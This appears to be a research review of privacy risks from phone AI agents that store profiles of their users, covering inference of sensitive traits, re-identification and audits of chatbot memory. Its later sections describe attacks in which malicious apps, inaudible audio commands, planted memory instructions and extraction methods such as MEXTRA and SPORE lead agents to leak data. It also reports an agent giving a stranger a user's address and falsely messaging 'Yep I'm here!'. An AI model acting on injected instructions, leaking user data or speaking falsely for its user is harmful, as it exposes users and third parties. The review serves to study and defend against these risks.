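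Predicting what a person will do next is hard for both people and models. *FingerTip 20K* reports that human annotators who saw a user's recent requests, the time and the type of place guessed the next request correctly in 30.3% of cases. The best general model was correct in 12.8%, and a small model that the researchers trained on 16,000 of the recorded tasks was correct in 26.0%. Time was the most useful clue. Without it, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 7.2% to 4.1%, a larger drop than without the place or the user's personal details.

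### What "prefers app A, 70%" leaves out

An agent could summarise a habit as a percentage. For example, if a user took 14 of their 20 rides with app A and the rest with app B, the agent could save "prefers app A, 70%".

Twenty rides are a small sample of the user's choices. If we assume that the user picks app A with some fixed probability on each ride, we can ask which probabilities are compatible with 14 out of 20. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range as

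[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of rides and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the range is 48% to 85%. The bottom of the range is below half, so these rides do not rule out a user who has no real preference between the two apps.

The saved percentage would be the same with more or less evidence:

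| Rides with app A | Saved entry | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | "prefers app A, 70%" | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | "prefers app A, 70%" | 48% to 85% |
| 140 of 200 | "prefers app A, 70%" | 63% to 76% |

Storing both counts, "14 of 20 rides", would take no more space and would let the agent calculate the interval.

Even the interval assumes that every ride is a separate choice with the same odds. Three different histories could produce 14 out of 20 rides with app A. The user might switch between the apps at random. They might have used app A for the first 14 rides and then switched to app B. Or they may take app A to work, because their employer pays for it, and app B at weekends. App A is a reasonable guess for the next ride in the first history and a poor one in the second. In the third, the best guess depends on the day of the week.

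The agent can also create evidence for its own guess. Suppose it chooses app A for the next 20 rides because of the saved entry, and the user accepts each time without much thought. App A now accounts for 34 of 40 recorded rides, or 85%, with an interval of 71% to 93%. The preference looks more certain, although the user has not made any new choice between the apps. Me-Agent's repeated searches for weight-loss tips could have inflated a preference in the same way. To prevent this, an agent would have to record who made each choice and count only the user's own.

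Documented phone agents mostly express the strength of a habit without percentages. HIM-Agent uses scores and frequencies. The comparison system that writes a profile labels its confidence in each preference as high, medium or low. Me-Agent comes closest to storing percentages because it is instructed to use them, but the preferences described earlier use words such as "often".

*FingerTip 20K* turns habits into percentages, but uses them as answers for a test instead of storing them in an agent's memory. The researchers sorted each person's requests by hour of the day and grouped those with similar meanings. In their example, between 12:00 and 13:00 a user has a 35% probability of ordering a hamburger and a 22% probability of playing music from their own playlist.

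Such figures can rest on very few events. The average participant submitted about 226 tasks, or about nine for each hour of the day if they were spread evenly. The 35% is also a share of only the requests that the user recorded in that hour. On many days they may have recorded nothing at noon, so an agent that used 35% as the daily chance of a hamburger order could suggest hamburgers too often.

### From weekday trips to a workplace

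In the third history, the user rides with app A on weekdays. Seven of the 14 rides leave 14 Elm Street between eight and nine in the morning and go to 200 Harbour Road. The other seven return in the early evening. The morning rides all start in the same hour and from the same type of place, so both entropies are zero. A system like HIM-Agent could save a routine with a request (a taxi to 200 Harbour Road), a time (eight in the morning) and a place (home).

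A language model that reads this entry may write "the user works at 200 Harbour Road", although no record contains that statement. The model infers it from the regular hours, the weekdays, the return trips and its general knowledge of how people live. The inference is probably right, but the user could instead be attending a course, working at a client's office for a month or visiting a relative in hospital.

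The agent can offer a taxi at eight without inferring why the user goes to Harbour Road. Labelling the address "workplace" helps only with other requests, such as "find lunch near work", and it adds a fact about the user's life that they may never have told the agent. A wrong label can also cause errors in every task that relies on it, whereas a wrong routine produces only an unwanted suggestion.

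### How well agents infer from a history

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) sets phone agents 133 tasks on a simulated phone, which Ning and colleagues later adopted. The phone holds connected records of its invented owner, Jordan Avery. In 46 of the tasks, the agent has to discover a pattern that is not stated in any of the apps. One task is to work out Jordan's commute, the most common route in the ride app, and then request a ride along it. Another is to find Jordan's regular running schedule, check the weather for that time and message the running group.

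Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, completing 54.3%, when it received a list of the elements on each screen as well as a screenshot. Apple makes that list available to developers on a Mac, so an agent sold to consumers could not use it. From screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 21.7% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 8.7%.

These scores are low largely because collecting the evidence takes many steps. The tasks involved an average of 4.4 apps, and just over half of the failures with the extra list occurred when the agent reached the 50-step limit. The experiment also shows that an agent can infer a routine from the apps' own records, although with a persistent profile it doesn't have to search them again each time.

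Ning and colleagues removed this obstacle by supplying the history as text, yet even the best agent got about a quarter of the inferable details wrong. The histories were also clearer than real ones, because when the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, human experts changed the invented data until it supported a definite answer. Agents would probably do worse with an ordinary person's records.

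The researchers examined failed tasks by hand and found that agents misused the history in two ways. Sometimes an agent did not notice that a choice depended on the user, so it never checked the history. At other times it recognised the choice but drew the wrong conclusion. More data could help with the second problem but would do little for the first. The agents also relied too much on the history. One model often considered asking the user, then decided to guess from past behaviour instead.

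KnowU-Bench, another test that includes user histories, can't separate these failures as clearly. Ning and colleagues point out that it doesn't mark which missing details an agent could find in the history and which only the user could supply.

### Changing preferences

Ten of Ning and colleagues' tasks involve a preference that has changed. In one, the user took most past flights in window seats but has always chosen the aisle in recent months. The agents made worse choices for the user on these tasks than on the test as a whole, although they carried out the basic operations about as well as usual. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that agents handle changed habits poorly even when they have the dates.

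One remedy is to give recent choices more weight. Suppose the user took 12 flights in a window seat and then four in an aisle seat. A simple count favours the window by 75% to 25%. If each flight instead counts for 0.7 times as much as the one after it, the four aisle seats have a combined weight of

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 2.53

and the 12 window seats have a combined weight of 0.79. The aisle now leads by 76% to 24%.

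This makes the agent quicker to notice a change but also easier to mislead. The latest flight carries 30% of the total weight, so one trip when only one kind of seat was left could noticeably shift the result. Whatever the weighting, the agent can't tell a lasting change from a temporary one on the day it happens, so it would do better to ask.

The agents rarely recognised such moments on their own. They asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They checked with the user much more reliably when they met an obstacle on the screen than when there was a conflict in the history.

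### What memory gains the user

Studies of phone agents report several benefits from memory, but some of these don't come from knowing the user. MemGUI-Bench found a gain of 21.9 percentage points from long-term memory, but that memory held experience of earlier tasks, not a profile of the user.

*FingerTip 20K* tested whether personal history helped GPT-4.1 guess what a user wanted to do from the first three screens of a task. The model was right 4.3% of the time with no history, 9.9% with the user's 20 most recent requests and 13.8% with a summary of the 20 past requests most relevant to the time and place. Choosing requests by relevance therefore helped more than taking the latest ones, though most guesses were still wrong.

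An agent can also learn from a history how a person likes to do things. The same researchers found that people's taps and swipes for a given kind of task resembled their own earlier ones more than those of people in other age groups. They trained a small model to follow these habits and asked the users to rate how well the actions suited them, even if the task failed. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 3.35 out of five, but the model completed only 12.5% of the tasks. UI-TARS, which made little use of personal habits, completed 38.5% and received a rating of 2.72. Because users were rating how well the actions suited them, the higher rating does not mean that they would have preferred the less reliable agent.

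The strongest evidence that a personal history helps comes from Ning and colleagues. One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. The full history of 3,051 events brought no further improvement. For each task, the agent could therefore get the whole benefit from less than 2% of the record. It would still need to search the full record to find those events, but the model that chooses the actions would not have to see the rest.

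With more history, the agents asked fewer unnecessary questions but did not get better at asking the necessary ones. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 33.6% of the details that only the user could supply when it had no history, but only 21.2% when it had the full history.

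## What a profile reveals that single records do not

A history that helps an agent fill in a request also lets other people work out things the user never stated. Often no single record contains the conclusion, which emerges only from several of them together. This is aggregation. Take the user who rides from Elm Street to Harbour Road, and suppose an agent has stored five entries:

- Home is 14 Elm Street.
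- Takes a taxi to 200 Harbour Road at eight on weekdays and returns in the early evening.
- Takes a taxi to 31 Mill Lane at seven on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday evenings and returns before midnight.
- Looks up low-potassium recipes.
- Orders dinner for one, usually from halal restaurants.

The building in Mill Lane houses a gym, a language school and a dialysis clinic, which treats people whose kidneys have failed. Dialysis patients typically attend three times a week for about four hours each time, and many have to limit the potassium in their diet.

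| Conclusion | Entries combined | How firm | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's name | Home address and weekday rides | Firm for anyone who can look up residents and staff | Another member of the household works there |
| The home is empty at known times | All the rides and the dinners for one | Firm that the user is out, weak that nobody else is in | A flatmate who cooks |
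| The user has kidney disease | Mill Lane rides and recipe searches | Fairly firm | The user works at the clinic or accompanies a patient |
| The user lives alone | Home address and dinners for one | Weak | A partner who works late |
| The user earns a good salary | Home address and daily taxis | Weak | The employer pays for the taxis |
| The user is Muslim | Halal dinners | Weak | The user likes the food |

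A sixth entry could change the last row. With a ride to a mosque every Friday, the conclusion about religion would be much firmer.

The kidney disease example shows how weak clues can combine into strong evidence. Suppose one in ten regular visitors to the building is a dialysis patient, so the odds that a given visitor is a patient are 1 to 9. If patients are ten times as likely as other visitors to come on three evenings a week, the odds for someone who does so are 10 to 9, or 53%. If patients are also 30 times as likely to look up low-potassium recipes, the odds for someone who does both are 300 to 9, or 97%. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the clues are independent within each group. A daughter who takes her father to dialysis and cooks for him breaks that assumption, because caring for him accounts for both her rides and her searches.

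Checking each entry for sensitive content would miss all this. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a similar problem in invented scenarios with several AI agents. No single agent reveals sensitive information, but someone can infer it by combining the agents' answers with a little outside knowledge.

### How few details single out one person

Two addresses can identify someone because few people share both. Suppose that in a city of a million, one resident in 500 lives in the user's neighbourhood and one in 200 works in the same district as the user. About ten people would match both by chance. If one in 50 also regularly visits a third place on the user's list, the expected number falls to 0.2.

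Researchers have measured this effect in phone data, though not in the memories of phone agents, by counting how often a few known details match exactly one person. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, used the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. The publisher had hidden the city and the dates, but the researchers recovered both by comparing the data with population maps and public holidays. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used phone company records that showed the nearest antenna and the hour. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a lower figure from Shenzhen.

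*On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (Achara, Acs and Castelluccia, 2015) examined which apps people had installed, and *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) examined which apps people had used.

| Study | Sample | Known details | People singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 100,000 people, 75 days | Two places with half-hour times | 97% |
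| Mishra and colleagues | Same | Home and work areas | 68% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Same | Home, work and one more frequent place | 91% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million people, three months | Four places with the hour | 98% |
| *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* | Phone users in Shenzhen | Four places with times | About 75% |
| Achara and colleagues | 54,893 Android users, seven months | Any four installed apps | Over 95% |
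| Sekara and colleagues | 3.5 million Android users in 33 countries, 12 months | Four of the person's apps, chosen at random | 21.8% |
| Sekara and colleagues | Same | The person's four least popular apps | 91.2% |

The home and work figures are the closest match to a phone agent's list of frequent destinations. Mishra and colleagues defined "home" as the map square where a person appeared most often between 10 pm and 6 am, and "work" as the square where they appeared most often between 9 am and 5 pm. An agent that stores street addresses has more precise information than a map square.

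Critics have argued that such results come from small datasets and that people can hide in a larger crowd. One estimate was that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the method behind that estimate on their own data. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. They could prove a lower bound of only 22% for four points, but 87% for five.

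Crowd size matters more for apps. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018), an earlier version of the large app study, reports that five random apps singled out 46% of people in a sample of a million but 32% in the full 3.5 million. Crowd size therefore probably explains part of the gap between the two app studies. The 91.2% is an upper bound, because an attacker would have to know a person's rarest apps. A phone agent's list of preferred apps is likely to contain popular ones, such as the main taxi and music services, so it identifies far fewer people than a list of destinations does.

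Places can also be sensitive in themselves. Mishra and colleagues studied people who had visited areas with hospitals, places of worship, political venues or similar sites. Knowing only the sensitive area a person visited most was almost never enough to single them out, but knowing their top three was enough for more than half of these people.

Putting a name to a singled-out record requires matching it with outside information, which used to take considerable manual work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language-model agents with web search can now do this for online profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers but kept details such as interests, institutions and the names of acquaintances, each too broad to identify the person alone. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that an earlier language-model system re-identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews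 that were meant to be anonymous. A phone agent's profile may make this matching unnecessary, because it can contain a home address and the names of relatives.

### What one task can show

*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested what a phone agent's screens reveal. The researchers invented 50 users with 25 personal attributes each and recorded an agent doing tasks in 16 Android apps. Each task produced about 11 screenshots, in which they placed seven to ten of a user's details, in places such as contact lists, chats and order records. Another model then tried to reconstruct the user's profile from the screenshots.

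GPT-5-mini, the best of five models, got 71.2% of the attributes right. It did best on identifiers such as names and phone numbers, at 87% to 93%. Behaviour and preferences were hardest, and most models got fewer than half right. An agent's persistent memory therefore contains the kind of information that is hardest to get from the screenshots of a single task.

The 71.2% figure needs careful interpretation because the paper describes it as a share of all the attributes in a profile, yet each task showed fewer than half of them. Either the score counts only the attributes shown, or the model guessed many of the rest. Guessing would have been easier than with real people, because a language model had filled in the invented profiles so that, for example, income matched occupation.

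The researchers also showed screenshots to 16 people and asked which kinds of information were at risk. Where participants saw little risk or were unsure, the models still inferred the information correctly in 32% of cases. Interests and occupation were typical examples, since they rarely appear directly on the screen.

### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

The best evidence on memories about real people comes from a chatbot. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Twenty-seven of them lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The histories of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

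ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers established this by searching the preceding message for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed an unusually worded request. They then used GPT-4o to classify the contents:

- 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it.
- 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Health was the most common.
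- 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.

More than half of the participants had at least one special-category entry, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. The legal categories are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The psychological category includes any wish, preference or goal, and these made up 73% of its entries. So although 52% of all entries were classified as psychological, that does not mean half of them exposed someone's inner life.

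The paper's headline result on accuracy is that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. That figure measures word overlap: on average, 84% of an entry's words appeared somewhere in the user's messages or earlier memories. An entry can reuse a person's words and still misrepresent them. A better guide is a second test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history:

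| Judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| The user stated it, or the entry paraphrased the user | 77% |
| A logical inference | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated this entry as weakly supported. The participant had never said they liked Nirvana, and the entry rests on the assumption that someone who asks for similar bands does. Some of the entries GPT-4o rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to.

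A larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found almost the same share of unrequested entries. Of 7,051 entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 95% were stored without an explicit request. Zaman and Hoque report that 41% disclosed health information, but they gave only 18% a risk score above the level for no personal health data. Much of the difference probably comes from entries that give only an age, a gender or an occupation. They also describe ChatGPT storing passing complaints, such as a cough with an evening fever, as lasting conditions. Both audits cover an older design of ChatGPT's memory that is no longer the default.

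Phone agents such as ClawGUI-Agent and Me-Agent also extract and store information about users without asking. The chatbot percentages do not apply to them, however, because people confide fears to a chatbot that they have no reason to mention when they order a taxi. A phone agent may therefore store less psychological information and more addresses, purchases and contacts.

The accuracy figures transfer even less well to phone agents. The auditors could compare an entry with the user's own words, but a phone agent also learns from actions, which come without an explanation. A ride to Mill Lane is good evidence that the phone's owner went there, but poor evidence of the reason. A phone agent's entries about places and purchases may therefore be more reliable than a chatbot's, while its entries about motives, tastes and health may be less reliable.

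### When the conclusion is wrong

If the agent wrongly infers that the daughter in the dialysis example has kidney disease, the error can harm her in much the same way as a true disclosure would. An employer or insurer who saw the entry could act on it without telling her. The agent might also offer her a ride to the clinic while a colleague can see her screen.

Correcting such an error can also reduce the user's privacy. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users who each held 80 conversations with an AI support agent. The users had 24 attributes taken from US census records, and a model tried to infer these from the agent's accumulated notes. The notes eventually revealed more when the agent could consult them during conversations. The agent would mention or assume something about the user, who often confirmed it or let it pass, and the agent then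 recorded it again.

Wrong assumptions persisted in the same way. Users could correct them only by giving the true answer, not by refusing to discuss the subject. After a user declined to talk about health insurance, for instance, the model's next guess tended to be "not covered". This guess exposed some uninsured people and mislabelled some insured ones.

The main experiment used simulated people and text conversations, and the pilot had eight human participants. But a phone agent's assumptions can go unchallenged even more easily, because it can act on them without mentioning them. If it searches only for halal restaurants, the user may never notice that the others are missing.

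### People who never agreed

The father in the dialysis example may never have used the agent, yet his daughter's profile records his kidney disease, treatment times and clinic. The same applies to Anna, whom ClawGUI-Agent could record as the user's sister, and to the mother whose address an agent needs to deliver groceries to her.

Some facts about a user are also facts about other people. The attributes that Kaneko and colleagues tried to infer include marital status, number of children, household size and household income. An agent that records its user as married with two children has also recorded information about the spouse and both children.

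Message senders have even less control. Suppose Sam texts the user, "Just out of the clinic, can you pick me up from Mill Lane?" The agent has to read the message to book the ride. It needs the address for only a few minutes, but if it saves the task, it may also keep Sam's name and the reason for the trip. Sam was writing to a friend and has no settings page for objecting to this. If several of Sam's friends used the same company's agent, the agents' stored memories could together hold a profile of Sam, although none of the studies here shows a company combining memories this way.

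### What apps and phone makers already know

One could reasonably object that companies already hold much of this information. Farzanehfar and colleagues note that Vodafone UK collects the movements of 20 million people. According to Sekara and colleagues, many apps send lists of a phone's other apps to data brokers, and one Chinese company sells app-usage data on more than 750 million smartphone users. Such data can help predict income, religion and relationship status. The 3.5 million records that Sekara and colleagues used came from a phone maker, Sony.

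The five entries offer a way to test what a phone agent adds:

| Who holds the data | Entries | Main conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi app | Home address and all the rides | Name, hours away from home, possible kidney disease |
| Mobile network | Approximate home and journeys | Name, hours away from home |
| Food delivery app | Home address and dinners | Possible religion, perhaps living alone |
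| Recipe site | Recipe searches | Interest in a diet |
| Phone agent that handled all these tasks | All five | All of the above, with kidney disease now probable |

The taxi company could work out the user's name and working hours without the agent. The agent makes the most difference to the conclusion about health, because it holds both the rides and the recipe searches, and no single app in the table does. With the invented odds used earlier, the rides alone give a 53% probability of kidney disease, and adding the recipe searches raises it to 97%.

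A company that already runs the user's maps, search engine and email might hold both without an agent. The profile gives such a company less new information than it would give a start-up whose agent gains access to dozens of other firms' apps. An agent also collects data only from the tasks people give it, while a mobile network records movements all day. The profile of someone who uses an agent twice a month could be much less detailed than what their mobile network already has.

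Cen and colleagues argue that a phone agent's screenshots are riskier than ordinary cloud data because they show many apps together. Their main experiment doesn't measure that difference, because each test used a task in one app and wasn't compared with that app's own records. How much more a cross-app profile reveals about real users is therefore still unmeasured.

The form of the data matters as well as the amount. A partner who picks up the unlocked phone could already open the taxi app, scroll through months of rides, look up the building in Mill Lane and work out why the user goes there. They could learn the same thing by reading a single memory entry that says "attends dialysis three evenings a week".

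## How stored details reach other people and companies

A phone agent's data can reach companies, strangers, criminals and courts, as well as a partner with the unlocked phone. The table lists the main routes and the strongest evidence for each. Incidents happened to real users, laboratory demonstrations used test devices or planted data, and argued risks follow from how the systems work.

| Route | What has to happen | Who receives the data | Evidence | If the agent has no persistent memory |
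|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | The agent sends its input to a company's servers | The company that runs the model | Normal operation | Screenshots still leave the phone |
| Provider's logs | The company saves that input | Its staff and anyone else with access | Laboratory demonstration of what screenshots reveal | Logs still hold screenshots |
| Disclosure by the agent | The agent types or sends a detail | An app's owner or another person | Incident with a different kind of assistant | The agent can still find details in apps and accounts |
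| Another user or a thief | Someone gets into the phone or the account | That person | Argued risk | They have to search the apps themselves |
| Malicious app or message | The agent follows an attacker's instructions | The attacker | Laboratory demonstrations on phone agents | The attack still works on data in apps |
| Extraction from memory | An attacker makes the agent repeat stored entries | The attacker | Laboratory demonstrations on other agents | Nothing to extract |
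| Breach | An attacker gets into the phone or the servers | The attacker | Argued risk | Logs and app accounts remain |
| Legal demand | A court or authority orders someone to hand over data | The authority or the other side in a lawsuit | Argued risk | Logs and app accounts remain |

Most of these routes exist even without persistent memory, because an agent can leak whatever is on the screen. With memory, it can also leak older information, often from other apps. Memory also lets attackers extract entries that no current screen shows, or plant an instruction that the agent saves and follows in a later task.

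### Sending data to a cloud model

Stored details can reach other companies even when the agent works as intended. Suppose the dialysis patient asks for a ride home from Mill Lane. The agent retrieves the home address, and perhaps also the entry about regular evening rides to Mill Lane, since both concern taxis. If the model runs in the cloud, the phone sends it both entries along with the screenshot. The taxi company needs only the two addresses, but the company that runs the model also receives the routine. That company may not be the agent's maker. MobileGPT, for example, sent its input to OpenAI's models.

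Screenshots can expose private details even when an agent has no memory. Shen (2026) points out in *CAPED* that they may show contacts, messages and signs of health problems unrelated to the request. A screenshot shows what one app displays at that moment, whereas a memory entry can include something the user did in another app months ago.

Memory can also reduce what leaves the phone. When PerPilot looks up a home address in a shopping app, the screens it passes through can show orders and account details. Once it has saved the address, it can send a single line instead of those screens. Whether memory increases or reduces exposure therefore depends on how selectively the agent retrieves entries.

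### Logs kept by the provider

The model uses its input for only a few seconds, but the company may save a copy. Cen and colleagues cite a default retention period of up to 30 days for some logs that companies keep to detect abuse. If an agent retrieves the same home address every weekday, a 30-day limit never clears the address from the logs, because new copies are added before the old ones expire.

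One experiment with invented users tested what someone could learn by viewing an agent's recorded screenshots, without being able to influence the agent. GPT-5-mini identified 74.7% of the personal details in the screenshots, and the weakest model identified 43.4%. Details in contact lists and on profile pages were easier to find than those in photo thumbnails or status-bar symbols.

The researchers tested screenshots, not logged memory entries. Their results are not evidence that any provider builds profiles from its logs. Retrieved memory entries would probably be easier to exploit than screenshots because they already state facts about the user in plain text.

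### When the agent tells an app or a person

A phone agent often has to disclose personal details to do its job, such as an address to book a taxi. Disclosure becomes a problem when the recipient doesn't need the detail, as with an optional field in a form, or when the user has not agreed to share it.

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. In September 2026, Muse agreed to sell his keyboard and gave the buyer his home address without his knowledge, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

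*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot Robb published of Muse's explanation. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb and Meta disagreed about whether he had given permission. David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar cases Meta had found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked correctly. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. He later traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an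 offer. Meta did acknowledge an error to the Associated Press, but apparently a different one, in which Muse had suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price for another item.

The incident shows that an assistant with access to an account can give a home address to a stranger. The address was already in Robb's Marketplace profile, so this is not evidence of a leak from an inferred profile. Muse also runs on a cloud computer, so it could have done this without using his phone's screen.

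A phone agent that has stored a user's address could mistakenly share it in an app that has never held it. If the agent had also learned the user's routine, it could tell a buyer when the user would be home. Both risks are based on argument rather than observed cases.

According to Grantham-Philips, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, complained that Muse monitored notifications on his Mac, including messages, though he hadn't specifically permitted it to. Meta says users have to turn on this access themselves.

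### Another user of the phone, or a thief

Someone with the unlocked phone, or who can sign in to the user's account on another device, could open the agent's list of memories if it has one. They could also ask the agent, for example, where the user goes on Tuesday evenings. Unless the agent checks who is asking, it may answer as it would answer the user.

Some apps, such as banking apps, require a PIN or fingerprint even on an unlocked phone. If the agent has saved a detail from one of these apps, the app's lock does not protect the saved copy, so the agent's memory would need its own lock.

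The risk that someone with access to the phone will read the agent's memory follows from the memory's design, and how large it is depends on the phone's settings. A thief who can't unlock the phone may get nothing from a memory stored there in encrypted form, while a partner who knows the PIN may be able to read it within a minute.

### Malicious apps

Phones normally stop one app from reading another's private data, but a phone agent can open both apps and carry the data across. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, tested this with apps they built to look ordinary. In one example, a user asks the agent to check a refund in a shopping app. The app requires a contact's phone number as "verification" before showing the result. The agent opens the user's contacts, reads a number and types it into the shopping app, which never had permission to read the contacts.

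The attacker needs control only of the malicious app, but the user must have it installed and ask the agent to do something in it. The app can obtain data in three ways:

- The agent reads the data in another app and types it into the malicious one.
- The agent uses a share button to send a whole item, such as a note or a contact card.
- The agent gives the malicious app permission to read the data itself.

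Sharing a whole item can reveal more than the app requested. In one demonstration, a single Google Keep note gave the app the user's travel dates and home address, and another person's name and phone number. An app granted permission to read the user's contacts may be able to keep reading them after the task ends.

Wu and colleagues tested nine phone agents with five models on Android, iOS and HarmonyOS. Apps obtained planted data in 13,835 of 14,650 runs, or 94.4%. The rate was lowest with Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 81.8%, and between 96% and 99% with the other four models. One of the agents, ClawGUI-Agent, stores facts about its user, and the apps obtained the planted data in about 95% of its runs.

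Of the 815 attacks that failed, 458 did so because the agent ran out of steps or repeated itself. Agents refused or cancelled the request in the other 357, only about 2.4% of all runs.

The researchers then added an instruction from the user to use only the current app's data and permissions. They tested it with one agent, Open-AutoGLM, and all five models:

| How the app obtains the data | Success without the instruction | Success with the instruction |
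|---|---|---|
| The agent reads and retypes it | 94.6% | 76.4% |
| The agent shares it | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| The agent grants permission | 94.7% | 14.7% |

The instruction worked best against permission requests, probably because granting a permission is a distinct step that a model can recognise, while typing a phone number into a form looks like part of an ordinary task.

The high success rates depended on the apps blocking progress until they got the data. When Wu and colleagues removed the block but kept the request for data, the apps succeeded in only 52% of the cases where the full attack had worked. The researchers did not put their apps in public app stores, so the results do not show how often users would encounter such an app. Four malware scanners flagged none of the apps they could check, which suggests routine scanning would miss them. Google's limit on which apps Gemini can operate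 should keep out an unknown malicious app, but a permitted app can still display text written by a stranger.

These tests targeted data in other apps and phone services, not in the agents' persistent memories. A stored home address might make the attack easier, because the agent could fill in the malicious form without opening a second app, which would give the user one less chance to notice.

### Messages and hidden commands

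An attacker may not need an app on the phone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) demonstrated an attack through sound on a commercially sold phone with the Doubao assistant. While the user talked to the assistant in a noisy office, an attacker with no access to the phone or its software played a command that people could barely hear. The assistant shared the user's live location through a navigation app and sent the link to the attacker by text message. The attack used the phone's current location, not a stored profile.

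Without persistent memory, a malicious instruction normally has to work during the task in which the agent reads it. Memory can let it last longer, as *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory systems, points out. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes how this can happen:

1. The user asks the agent a question about a document from outside.
2. The document contains an unrelated instruction, which the agent mistakes for the user's preference and saves.
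3. In a later task, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event.
4. The agent retrieves the saved instruction and adds the attacker's account to the guest list, which reveals the event to the attacker.

The user may see nothing suspicious in the later task, because the document is no longer open. These agents handled office work, but a phone agent that writes its own profile could be vulnerable to a similar attack. If it mistook a line in a text message for a preference, the line could stay in the profile for a long time. Me-Agent's rules against deleting preferences would make the line harder to remove.

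### Extracting stored entries

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack that tries to make an agent repeat the past requests it retrieves from memory as examples for a new task. The attacker can only send requests to the agent. The researchers tested the attack on an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and another that shops online, each with 200 past requests in its memory.

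Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, note that many companies now separate each user's memory, which blocks an attacker who signs up as another user. Their attack, SPORE, gets around this separation. The attacker runs an online tool, such as a weather service, that the victim's agent uses. The tool's replies influence which memories the agent retrieves, and the agent then sends those memories to the tool in its next request.

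| Study | Attacker's access | Agent | Opportunities | Stored records recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* | Can send requests to the agent | Health records | 30 requests | 50 of 200 |
| *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* | Can send requests to the agent | Online shopping | 30 requests | 26 of 200 |
| Gao and colleagues | Runs a tool that the agent uses | Locally built agent with medical conversations in memory | 200 user requests that call the tool | 80% of 200 |
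| Gao and colleagues | Runs a tool that the agent uses | Simulated agent | 20 user requests that call the tool | 47% |

None of the agents in the table operated a phone. The studies also gave attackers different levels of access and different numbers of opportunities, so comparing their percentages does not show which kind of agent is safest.

MEXTRA recovered only part of each memory, largely because its prompts often retrieved the same entries. The health agent retrieved four past requests at a time, so 30 prompts could have produced 120 different requests, but they produced 50. A larger memory exposed more entries but a smaller share of them. The attack recovered 31 requests from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

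A phone agent's memory usually belongs to one person. An attacker who can only send requests would need that person's phone or account, so the risk comes mainly from thieves and people who share the phone. MEXTRA suggests that hiding the list of memories from them may not be enough if they can still question the agent.

SPORE is closer to the danger from malicious apps, since the attacker does not need the victim's account. It recovered about 60% of the records when the agent retrieved two entries at a time and 90.5% when the agent retrieved six. Sending the model fewer entries could therefore limit what an attacker gets as well as what the provider receives.

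The attack was sometimes noticeable. In the main test with GPT-5-mini, the user received a proper answer to 61.5% of requests, and the rest ended in an error. To work with only 20 opportunities, SPORE used the agent's memory to restart the attack during later requests.

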